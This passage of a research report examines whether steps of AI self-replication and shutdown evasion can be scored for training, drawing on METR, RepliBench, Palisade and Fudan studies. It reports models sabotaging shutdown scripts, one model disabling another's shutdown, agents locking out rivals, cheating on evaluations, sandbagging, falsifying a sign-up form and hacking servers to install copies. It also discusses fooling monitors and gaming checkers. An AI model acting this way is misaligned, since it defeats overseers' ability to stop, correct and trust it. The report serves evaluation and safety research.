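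Almost every obvious way of scoring this experiment would have been misleading. A checker that counted invoices would have recorded more than $12,000 of business, and one that counted payments received would have credited Grok with $5 of its own money. The bank balances fell by only $360 in total, but they leave out about $2,800 that the researchers paid to run the models.

For replication, that last omission is the most serious, because an agent that has to support itself needs

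revenue − business costs − computing costs > 0

Total sales can look respectable without showing whether a business breaks even. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives more than $14,000 in sales for its seven real vending machines and notes that these are not profits. To break even, each of the seven agents would have needed to take in about $150 a day.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and were not allowed to send unsolicited messages. All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they made twelve sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

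GPT-6.2 Astra won, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Claude made eleven of the twelve sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. The business with the highest revenue, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, took in $338 but had the biggest loss, $503.

Training on these profits could reward agents for spending little. Astra's five businesses lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254. When each is compared with the group's average, the one that lost $18 gets the largest reward, and it lost so little because it hardly spent anything. All fifteen businesses lost money, so an agent that never opened one would have scored higher than any of them. Some of Claude's advertising might have paid off in later weeks, but after 77 hours the balance reflects only the expense. A longer test would measure that advertising more fairly, but it would make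 each attempt slower and more expensive.

The experiment also shows how a crude check can penalise honesty. Neon twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form. Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". A checker that looked only for a completed form would give Neon the better score.

Andon Labs' simulated shop isn't directly comparable to its real businesses, since the shop runs for a year and comes with a working sales location, while the businesses ran for three days and started from nothing. But starting from nothing is much of what the simulation leaves out, including the need to find customers, which the simulation generates with a formula.

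### The steps compared

| Step | What the checker reads | One attempt | What a simulation leaves out | How to pass without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a computer | Provider's records of the account, payment and machine | Minutes; cheap | Secret fraud rules, bans, shortages | Edit the records or find the verification code |
| Obtaining weights | Fingerprint of the copied files | Seconds to hours; cheap with a small model | Guards who react | Download files that the task's author left unprotected |
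| Starting a working copy | The copy's answers and completed tasks | Minutes to hours; needs suitable chips | Little, if the machines are real | Forward questions to the original model |
| Passing an identity check | One field: verified or not | Minutes; cheap | Better verifiers and human reviewers | Have a person open the account, or exploit a quirk of one verifier |
| Earning money | Balance, minus all costs | Hours in simulation, weeks or more in reality; expensive | Finding customers, the law, unhappy clients | Pay yourself, withhold refunds, or leave out computing costs |

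A program can read the end state of every step, so the first of the five conditions for trainability hardly separates them. A lab can reset everything except real banks and customers. No agent passed the institute's identity check, and none of fifteen attempts made a real profit. Cost is a problem mainly for getting money and, to a lesser extent, for starting large copies. The steps differ most in how well the check matches the task, and that match generally gets worse as the outcome depends more on other people.

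A ranking of signals is not a ranking of what models do well. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at simplified versions of getting computing power and money, and weaker at setting up copies, although copies are easier to check properly. Some of this may simply reflect how hard the institute made each task. From the cleanest signal to the least clean, the order is roughly this:

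1. **Copying weights that the agent can already read.** The fingerprint is close to conclusive, and the test can use real files and real machines.
2. **Starting a working copy.** This can also happen on real machines, but the checker has to rule out relays, and each attempt ties up hardware.
3. **Renting a computer.** The verdict is just as sharp, but it applies to a simulated company that never changes its mind about a customer.
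4. **Taking weights from a defended network.** The fingerprint works as well as before, but the simulation lacks the people whose reactions would often decide the outcome. Successes are also rarer, so there is less to learn from.
5. **Passing an identity check.** Attempts are quick and the answer is a plain yes or no, but a yes mostly measures the weakness of one verifier.
6. **Earning money.** The result arrives late, mixes skill with luck and looks the same whether the agent earned the money honestly or not. A simulation makes practice possible by supplying the customers, who are the part that agents have found hardest to get.

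## Why is evading shutdown hard to score when the defender adapts?

An agent that has a computer, a working copy of itself and perhaps some money still has to keep the copy running after somebody decides to switch it off. *RepliBench* calls this persistence. It is easy to score if a short program does the switching off. The program tries to end a process at a set time, and a minute later the scorer checks whether the process is still running. An attempt takes minutes, the environment resets at once, and the result is unambiguous.

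### A fixed script

Palisade Research began publishing tests of roughly this kind in 2025. It had thirteen leading models solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model learned that the next fetch would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

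Resisting shutdown is clearly not difficult for models that do it in nine runs out of ten, so the experiment mainly measures propensity. Researchers have since argued over what kind of propensity it found. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, reported a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed unsure whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown mattered more. It often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When the instructions clearly put shutdown first, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even after the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

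Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than fetching the next problem immediately. By their rule, Gemini complied in 7% of runs under the original instructions, but the other 93% included runs in which it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Even with a fixed script and a simple end state, the measured resistance rate can depend heavily on what evaluators decide to count as resistance.

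Confusion about instructions may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. One of the researchers told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that blocking a shutdown because it would interrupt a task is the reasoning people worry about, whether or not the model has a survival instinct. The checker can't identify the motive, because the process is still running in either case.

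In a Shanghai AI Laboratory test described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each agent had to keep its own service available on a cluster of machines while an automated process repeatedly cut the number of running copies. The process would also cut any copies the agent added to that service, so to pass, the agent had to set up a separate service, which the process left alone.

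Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 started a new copy in at least one run, but only seven ever passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, passing 70% of its runs. Mistral Small 3.1 started new copies in every run but never passed, because it kept adding them to the service that was shrinking. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded by setting up a separate service, but treated this as a failure and set up another after finding that the original was still losing copies. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

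The failures show that even a fixed opponent can require some adaptation. But this opponent was a process with only one rule, and it never touched a second service. A model trained on the task would need to learn that only once. A human administrator, by contrast, could delete the second service if they found it.

### When people investigate

Human defenders can notice something odd, look into it and start searching in new places. Evading them means continuing to avoid detection and shutdown, so a check at a single moment can't confirm success. A copy that has run for six months may be discovered tomorrow, or the defenders may have already found it and be watching it before they act. A checker that measures uptime would report six months in either case.

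An agent's score also depends on what the defenders monitor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught this person almost immediately. A score for evading shutdown therefore means little without a description of the defender.

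A simple calculation shows how slowly evidence builds up. Suppose defenders have the same chance, h, of discovering a copy in every month that it runs. The chance that it survives n months is

(1 − h)^n

At h = 0.1, the chance of surviving a year is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Survives a month | Survives a year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 89% | 70% |
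| 5% | 95% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 90% | 28% | 2% |
| 20% | 80% | 7% | 0.03% |

A month-long test would barely distinguish the copies in the first and third rows, because both usually survive that long. After three years, one will probably still be running and the other almost certainly won't be.

A clean record is also weak evidence of low risk. If a single copy survives for a year, its monthly risk of discovery could still be as high as 22%, because a copy with that risk has about a 5% chance of lasting that long. Showing with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below 1% would take about 300 months without a discovery.

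You could collect those 300 months by running 300 copies for a month each, but only if the risk is constant over time and independent across copies. Neither is likely, because an investigation may take longer than a month to produce results, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Defenders who learn to recognise one such habit might find many copies at once.

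A 28% success rate would normally be excellent for training, since over 99% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain both survivors and failures. But each group would take a year, and the result would give no hint about which of the year's thousands of actions led to a copy's discovery. Success would also be rarer in longer runs, with about one copy in sixteen lasting two years, compared with four or five lasting one year.

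Meanwhile, the defenders learn, which raises the risk of shutdown over time. If the monthly risk starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point each month, the chance of surviving a year is 13%, compared with 28% if the risk stays at 10%. By then, the defenders have changed their methods, so lessons from the first few months are out of date.

Recruiting people to play the defenders wouldn't produce much data either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise examined what officials would recommend, not whether investigators could find an agent, but a contest with real investigators would be at least as hard to repeat thousands of times.

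METR's findings at the big AI companies in early 2026 are consistent with this. Agents did work that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries. They could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Wei's rule would predict this pattern, but it could also arise simply because outwitting people is hard, and METR's findings don't show which explanation is right.

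### Training against an opponent

Games have adaptive opponents too, and computers have become extremely good at them. In self-play, a system trains against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponent improves as it does. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, trace the method from checkers and backgammon to chess, Go and StarCraft II. Perhaps a developer could similarly train an agent and its pursuers together.

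Kumar and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the problem than chess is. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer and each tries to be the last one running, so the simulator can score survival against a hostile opponent. A language model wrote and revised the programs. Those developed against one fixed opponent were narrow specialists. As a group they beat or matched 283 of 294 human-designed programs, but a typical one beat only a little over a quarter of them. When each new program faced all of its predecessors, later programs did better against human designs they had not faced before.

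Network security has the same weakness. Researchers nearly always test simulated defenders against attackers that follow fixed rules. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small language model to plan attacks on simulated networks, using Group Relative Policy Optimization and a reward calculated by the simulator. The model lowered the scores of four leading defenders by an average of 628% (scores can go below zero). This is good evidence that a checkable reward can train an agent against a defender that reacts. But the defenders had stopped learning before the contest began, and the drop in their scores shows that a good score against a fixed opponent may be a poor guide to performance against a different one.

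The attacker and the defender can learn at the same time. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained a model to attack other language models while those models trained to resist it. Using several defenders instead of one made the attacks more varied, and the defenders became more robust on tests not used in training. In simulated computer networks, *The MAL Simulator* (2026) found that trained attackers significantly raised the costs of trained defenders, and it recommends adding such attackers to the pool that defenders train against.

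An agent can be trained against an adaptive opponent, but it is hard to build one that resembles the real opponent. A Go program trains on the same board and under the same rules as in a real match, so a human champion has no extra moves. A simulated investigator, like a simulated cloud provider, has only the moves that its programmer thought of. It might read logs and switch off machines, but it can't call a cloud provider or ask a colleague whether a bill looks right unless somebody programmed those moves. Training against more varied opponents helps with the differences between them, but opponents in the same simulator all share its omissions.

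A developer could also accept a proxy such as uptime, but a copy that nobody looked for would then score the same as one that withstood a search. A program can easily read uptime and use it to rank attempts, as it can with a bank balance. A simulation could fit twelve months of investigation into an afternoon, removing most of the delay. An agent trained this way might still learn something useful, such as how to restore a failed service.

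Agents could also be one another's opponents, which is much cheaper than hiring investigators. Anthropic has seen them take on this role without being asked. In an experiment published in August 2026, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that somebody was sabotaging their work and began to sabotage in return. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised some of their own code as a rival's.

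Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified each as ending in force, passivity (all but one agent gave up) or a truce, or as unsettled. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these episodes one agent had first locked the others out.

These opponents adapted, and the end state was easy to check by seeing which language the program was running in. But scoring agents on that end state would give them the wrong incentive, because it would pass an agent that locked out its rivals and fail one that stood down as part of a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages and the losers gave way, and the check would have failed those losers. Winning such a fight would also reveal little about how well an agent could evade people.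 The rivals were copies of the same model working on the same machine for a few hours, while a human defender may own the machine and has no such deadline.

### Could authorities shut down hidden copies?

Outside a simulation, h depends on who is searching and how hard. METR argued in 2024 that authorities might struggle to shut down agents spread across many small, hidden computer clusters, although its authors disagreed about how practical a shutdown would be.

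The pessimistic argument is that, with enough clusters, at least one is likely to survive. If ten clusters each have a 28% chance of surviving a year, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 96%. Even if authorities found nine of them, the tenth could start the process again.

The optimistic argument is that a larger population of agents can do more work but is also easier to detect and needs more chips. Stopping the crimes that might pay for those chips is hard, but stopping the purchases may be easier. If the clusters all run the same model and behave the same way, their chances of being detected are also unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, where finding one exposes all the others, the chance that any survive is no higher than the chance that a single cluster would.

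Both arguments could be right, since authorities might keep rogue agents few and poor without finding all of them. That would count as a successful shutdown if the test is meant to assess the risk from millions of copies, but not if one surviving copy is enough to cause serious harm.

METR found that agents inside AI companies could not withstand a determined shutdown, but those companies control the machines and can inspect them. The finding is weaker evidence about copies on computers that nobody has identified. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers still don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The most direct test would be to release such a system and try to stop it, so good data may not be available for a long time.

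## What did METR and the UK AI Security Institute test, and what did they find?

Without releasing an agent, evaluators can test whether it can set up a server or create a Bitcoin wallet. METR began testing such steps in 2023 and then moved towards measuring general ability. The UK AI Security Institute continued to focus on replication and built a larger set of tests for it.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

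Kinniment and colleagues built four agents. The simplest connected GPT-4 to a command line and little else. The second, also based on GPT-4, could delegate parts of a job to new copies of itself and to a helper that browsed the web. The third used the same setup with a pre-release version of GPT-4, and the fourth was a similar agent built on Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

Each agent attempted twelve tasks:

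- **Finding information:** a password in a filesystem, the ten most-read BBC stories, the number of valid votes in an Austrian election, and the email addresses of two people who had recently joined a company.
- **Using tools and services:** create a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, and count the dogs in a picture.
- **Running AI models:** install an open-weight model on a rented server, write a new language-model agent, make the agent restart after a stoppage, and train a small model to handle longer texts.
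- **Deceiving someone:** obtain a student's university login with a fake email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the team intercepted the emails.)

The team chose tasks that it thought were easier than replication. An agent that could replicate in messy real conditions ought to solve most or all of them, so failure would be good evidence that an agent could not yet replicate, but success would prove much less. The team also supplied the necessary accounts for most tasks, because the agents often failed to open their own.

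A person graded every run as complete, partially complete or not complete, following written criteria. On the BBC task, for example, any correct headline earned partial credit. People also vetted actions that would affect the outside world, and played the student who received the fake email. A program could easily have graded some tasks, such as counting the dogs in a picture, because the answer is a number. It would have had more trouble with the fake email task, where the grade depended partly on whether a copied login page looked convincing. Because every attempt involved a person, training an agent on the suite would have been very slow.

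The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many steps, but they got stuck when something went wrong. On the fake-email task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made a login page that would not have fooled anyone, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page.

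Claude had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart within five minutes of stopping. It guessed the scaffold's location incorrectly, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the scaffold down. The machine held only a dummy scaffold, so Claude did not switch itself off.

These runs are good evidence that the agents were unreliable, but we can learn little from them about whether training could have improved the agents. Each agent attempted each task once, for 48 runs in total. An agent with a 10% chance of passing a task would most likely fail its only run, even though a task with that success rate is good for training. The team also used a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, which suits a test but removes much of the variation between attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

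Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA, and that casual users who couldn't fine-tune the models were highly unlikely to get them close. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, writing that their tests gave no good assurance about models built with a hundred times the effective computing power unless somebody ran further tests during training. They also expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, even if it wasn't aimed at ARA. Their direct evidence for this was thin, consisting of the three extra tasks that the released GPT-4 completed. Agents did improve enormously over the next two years, but developers changed the models' size, data and training all at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

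### METR's move to general ability

ARA was a useful idea, but it was hard to say exactly at what level it became dangerous. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, one member of the team tried to define a more concrete threshold, describing the attempt as rough and comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

Beth Barnes, one of the leaders of the 2023 work, explained why it is hard to tie a test score to a real-world harm in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). An evaluator starts with the harm, imagines a scenario that leads to it, works out what a model would have to do in that scenario, and turns those activities into experiments. A mistake at any step produces a score with no clear connection to the harm.

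By October 2024 METR was testing general autonomous ability, with a focus on AI research and development. Barnes (2024), in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, wanted a score that would rise smoothly as models became more dangerous and that evaluators could compare with human performance. The score also had to cover a wide range of work, so that a model that was very good at one narrow task wouldn't trigger expensive precautions it didn't warrant.

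Barnes also said that an agent gathering resources on its own, while people tried to stop it, would need to be very robust, but that a company could get a lot of research out of agents that often break things if people built enough structure around them. If so, automated AI research could become a serious concern while agents were still too unreliable to survive on their own. Barnes did not give this as METR's reason for putting research first, but it would be a sensible one.

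In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still named "rogue replication" as one of its two key threat models, alongside AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. But it used a general measure, the time horizon, to judge the risk instead of running a set of replication tasks.

To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each task in a large set, mostly by paying people to do them. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can keep going. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was 2 hours 42 minutes. At an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an unsupervised agent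 would need, it was only about half an hour.

METR then extended the trend as aggressively as it thought reasonable and got a horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. For example, a self-sustaining agent might well have to set up the software that runs a language model so that it survives hardware failures, which METR expected to take a human expert more than 20 hours. METR also noted that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Earlier agents had solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

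This argument is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to replicate, but weaker for one that has practised. A time horizon is an average over many kinds of software work, so a model that had practised renting servers and starting copies thousands of times could be much better at those tasks than its average suggests. METR assumed in its forecast that development would stay on trend, but said it could not rule out a break.

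The measurement itself ran into trouble the following summer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
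|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 hours to 11,400. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating as success had only raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50. (OpenAI had to approve what METR published about both models. METR says that the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post did not change its conclusions.)

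Besides the cheating, METR had already reported in its progress update for December 2025 to February 2026 that its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so many of them that METR could hardly tell which models were stronger. It had also begun studying what models tend to do unasked and whether they can tamper with evaluations.

METR now combines several kinds of evidence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment of these risks into alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. Control concerns whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. To study this, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's November 2026 capability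 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and the skills that matter for speeding up AI research.

In this work, replication now comes up mostly as the question of rogue deployments inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used agents' performance on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, incidents that companies had reported, and information on how well the companies' monitors worked. This combination gives a better picture of what an agent could get away with at a particular company, but it doesn't produce a replication score that can be tracked from one model to the next.

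### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute did set out to produce such scores. It adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method in which analysts start with a failure and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. Here the failure was an AI system replicating across the internet. The institute traced it back to the four capabilities described earlier (obtaining weights, replicating onto computers, obtaining resources and persistence) and divided them until each piece was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks, each of which might contain easier and harder variants of the same job. The institute's post gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

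All the tests ran in sealed-off environments, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. Splitting the problem into pieces works well for jobs like opening an account, but it leaves out the hard part of persistence. In one persistence task, the agent has to build a system that directs a network of machines according to a fixed specification. This takes substantial engineering and has a clear end state, but it doesn't test whether the agent can keep the machines running while someone is looking for them.

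In spring 2025 the institute tested seven leading models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest variants. These are pass@10 scores, so a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transaction. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. They also struggled with the more realistic defences around model weights, and with setting up copies from scratch that would keep running.

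The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model for the report.

The 60% is an average success rate on 11 evaluations, and it doesn't show that models could do 60% of replication by 2025. The 11 evaluations cover all four capabilities but make up only a little over half of the suite. A model that averaged 60% on them would average 33% overall if it failed everything else and 78% if it passed everything else. Because the 60% is a success rate, it also can't be compared with the spring count of families above 50% at pass@10. The evaluations also aren't equal shares of the job. For example, a model that can do everything except keep a copy running has not done three-quarters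 of replication in any useful sense.

The upward trend is much harder to dispute, because a rise from under 5% to over 60% on the same evaluations is far too large to be luck. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then, so the 2025 scores are out of date, especially on the identity check, where the institute expected quick gains.

### What a pass@10 score means for training

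Pass@10 is close to the right measure for training, though it seems generous to count a task as solved when an agent fails nine times out of ten.

Take a single task with independent attempts, each of which passes with probability p. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 50%, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. At that rate, a group of sixteen attempts contains both passes and failures about 67% of the time, which gives the training algorithm a difference in outcomes to learn from.

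| Pass@10 | Success rate of one attempt | Groups of sixteen that are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 90% | 21% | 97% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.9% |

So the model usually fails a task at the 50% mark, but a developer could start training on it immediately, without demonstrations or easier versions. If the conversion held for every task in those 15 families, developers could have started training this way on three-quarters of RepliBench's families by spring 2025.

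It may not hold for every task, because a family's score can average over several of them. Suppose the model always passes one of a family's two tasks and never passes the other. The average pass@10 is still 50%, but no group of attempts at either task is useful. The institute's count is higher for whole families than for their hardest variants, which suggests that at least some families are uneven in this way, so a developer would have to check each task separately.

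Barnes encountered the same issue in 2024. On METR's AI research tasks, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when METR split eight hours of computing time into separate half-hour attempts and kept the best result. This may not be a fair measure of ability, because most real work has no clear score and can't be restarted, so nobody can simply keep the best attempt. But where a task has a clear score and can be restarted, Barnes expected later training to raise a model's single-attempt performance to about the level of its best of many. Yue and colleagues' maths results support this expectation, even though the researchers doubt that training adds new abilities.

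If Barnes is right, a pass@10 score on a simulated task roughly indicates what a trained model could do on its first try, but only in the simulation.

### When models don't try

Both the conversion and the scores assume that the model makes a real attempt each time, but the institute found that models sometimes didn't. Besides the refusals and false reports of success described earlier, some models handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions to continue.

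Even occasional avoidance can change a result. Suppose a model passes a task 6.7% of the time when it tries, but gives up without trying in half its runs. Its measured success rate would be about 3.3%, and its pass@10 would fall from 50% to 29%. The result would no longer appear in a table of families above 50%, although the model's ability is the same.

Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", would be more worrying than an ordinary refusal because evaluators might not notice it. The institute found that some models can sandbag when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own test runs for signs that a model was reasoning about sandbagging unasked. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. This is fairly reassuring about models that write down their reasoning, but it can't rule out a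 model that underperforms without mentioning it.

Poor scaffolds lower scores too. The institute found that on a well-known set of software problems, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold in late 2024, when the gap was widest. Barnes replied "Basically we can't" when someone asked how METR could know that a low score didn't just reflect weak elicitation.

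A model's tendency to refuse also offers little protection against someone who trains it on these tasks. Attempts in which the model refuses fail the check, and as long as other attempts in the group pass, the algorithm makes refusing less likely, as it would any other failure. The 2023 team had to rewrite refusals by hand to see what the model could otherwise do, but reinforcement learning could remove many of them as a by-product.

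Cheating has the opposite effect and raises scores, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators therefore need to read at least some of the runs before treating a raw score as a lower or upper bound on a model's ability.

### Parts and wholes

A model exactly at the 50% mark on a RepliBench task has a 50% chance of completing it within ten tries, which is about 6.7% per try if the tries are independent. For one such task from each of the benchmark's four areas, again assuming independence, the chance of completing all four is about one in 16 (0.5^4) with ten tries at each, but only about one in 50,000 (0.067^4) with one try at each. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the agent can try again after failing. It can usually retry a botched installation, but it may not get another chance after setting off an alarm in the network that holds the weights.

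Testing steps separately also misses problems that carry over from one step to the next. Each test starts from a state its author prepared, but in a full attempt the agent starts each step with whatever it left behind in the last one. It might rent a machine and only later find that the weights don't fit on it, or spend so much in the first month that it can't pay for the second. Suspicion can also build up, since a new account that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious to an investigator who already knows about a large file transfer. The institute notes that a real system would have to complete its actions in sequence while remaining undetected, and none of the component scores measures that.

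The reverse inference, that a model which fails the component tasks can't replicate, is more useful to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release. It still depends on the fault tree being right about what replication requires. An open-weight model could fail every test of stealing weights and still be able to replicate, because its weights are already public. An agent that fails the identity check could also replicate if it can get what it needs without passing one.

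## Can AI agents now complete the whole chain from one machine to the next?

Since late 2024, several research groups have tested all the steps of self-copying in one run, by starting an agent on one machine and asking it to make a working copy on another. These tests give a success rate for the whole chain, which component tests don't, and that rate indicates whether a developer could start training an agent on the full task.

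Published success rates range from 0% to over 80%, but they measure different things. In some studies the agent copied its own weights, and in others it installed a different model. Some researchers also gave their agents far more help than others did.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

A team at Fudan University ran the first widely reported tests. In December 2024 it announced that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. Its follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models (30 in one passage) with ten trials each. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once.

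Each agent received the goal but no instructions on how to reach it. It had to log in to a second machine, transfer its weights and scaffold, install any missing software, and start everything. A trial counted as a success if the model and the scaffold were both running on the second machine and responding to requests. The team mainly chose open-weight models because a copied scaffold that relied on, say, OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched the model off.

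Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been capable of succeeding, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently concluded that their models posed little risk of self-replication, although those models ranked well above the models the Fudan team tested on public leaderboards. The companies had mostly tested separate sub-tasks. The Fudan team also pointed out that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolds for anyone to reproduce the results.

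The main criticism of the Fudan work is that its agents already had access to the target, so none of them had to take over a computer. The two "machines" were also containers, isolated compartments on a single physical server, and the weights never had to cross a guarded network. The paper openly defines self-replication as creating a separate running copy on a device that the system can already access. In further trials, some agents still succeeded when the target had missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space. Those trials answer the concern that the installation was too easy, but they don't show how an agent would get the second machine.

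### Breaking in first

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research added the missing step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In their experiment, models broke into computers and used the copies they installed to attack more machines. A single prompt told the agent to break into a server running a web application, find login details there, and install a complete model and scaffold. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team carried out more than 1,000 runs with various models, prompts and targets.

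These are the results on the first target:

| Agent | Weights it copied | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
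| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

In the runs behind the most quoted figure, 81%, Claude installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than a copy of itself. The researchers gave Claude and GPT Qwen's weights because an agent that uses a closed model over the internet has no access to that model's weights. The working copy was therefore a weaker model, which would have to manage the next break-in by itself. Only the Qwen rows show self-replication. Air and colleagues present the closed models' results as an estimate of what open-weight models could do once they catch up.

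Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. On these easy targets, nearly all of the improvement was in moving files and getting a model to run. This is ordinary technical work that an agent can practise on real machines without attacking anybody.

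Many of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed at a different point, the handoff to a second agent. The whole job would not fit in the model's context window, so the first agent was supposed to start a second one to do the copying. The first agent took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second found the model files in only 12. Testing breaking in and copying separately would not have revealed this kind of problem.

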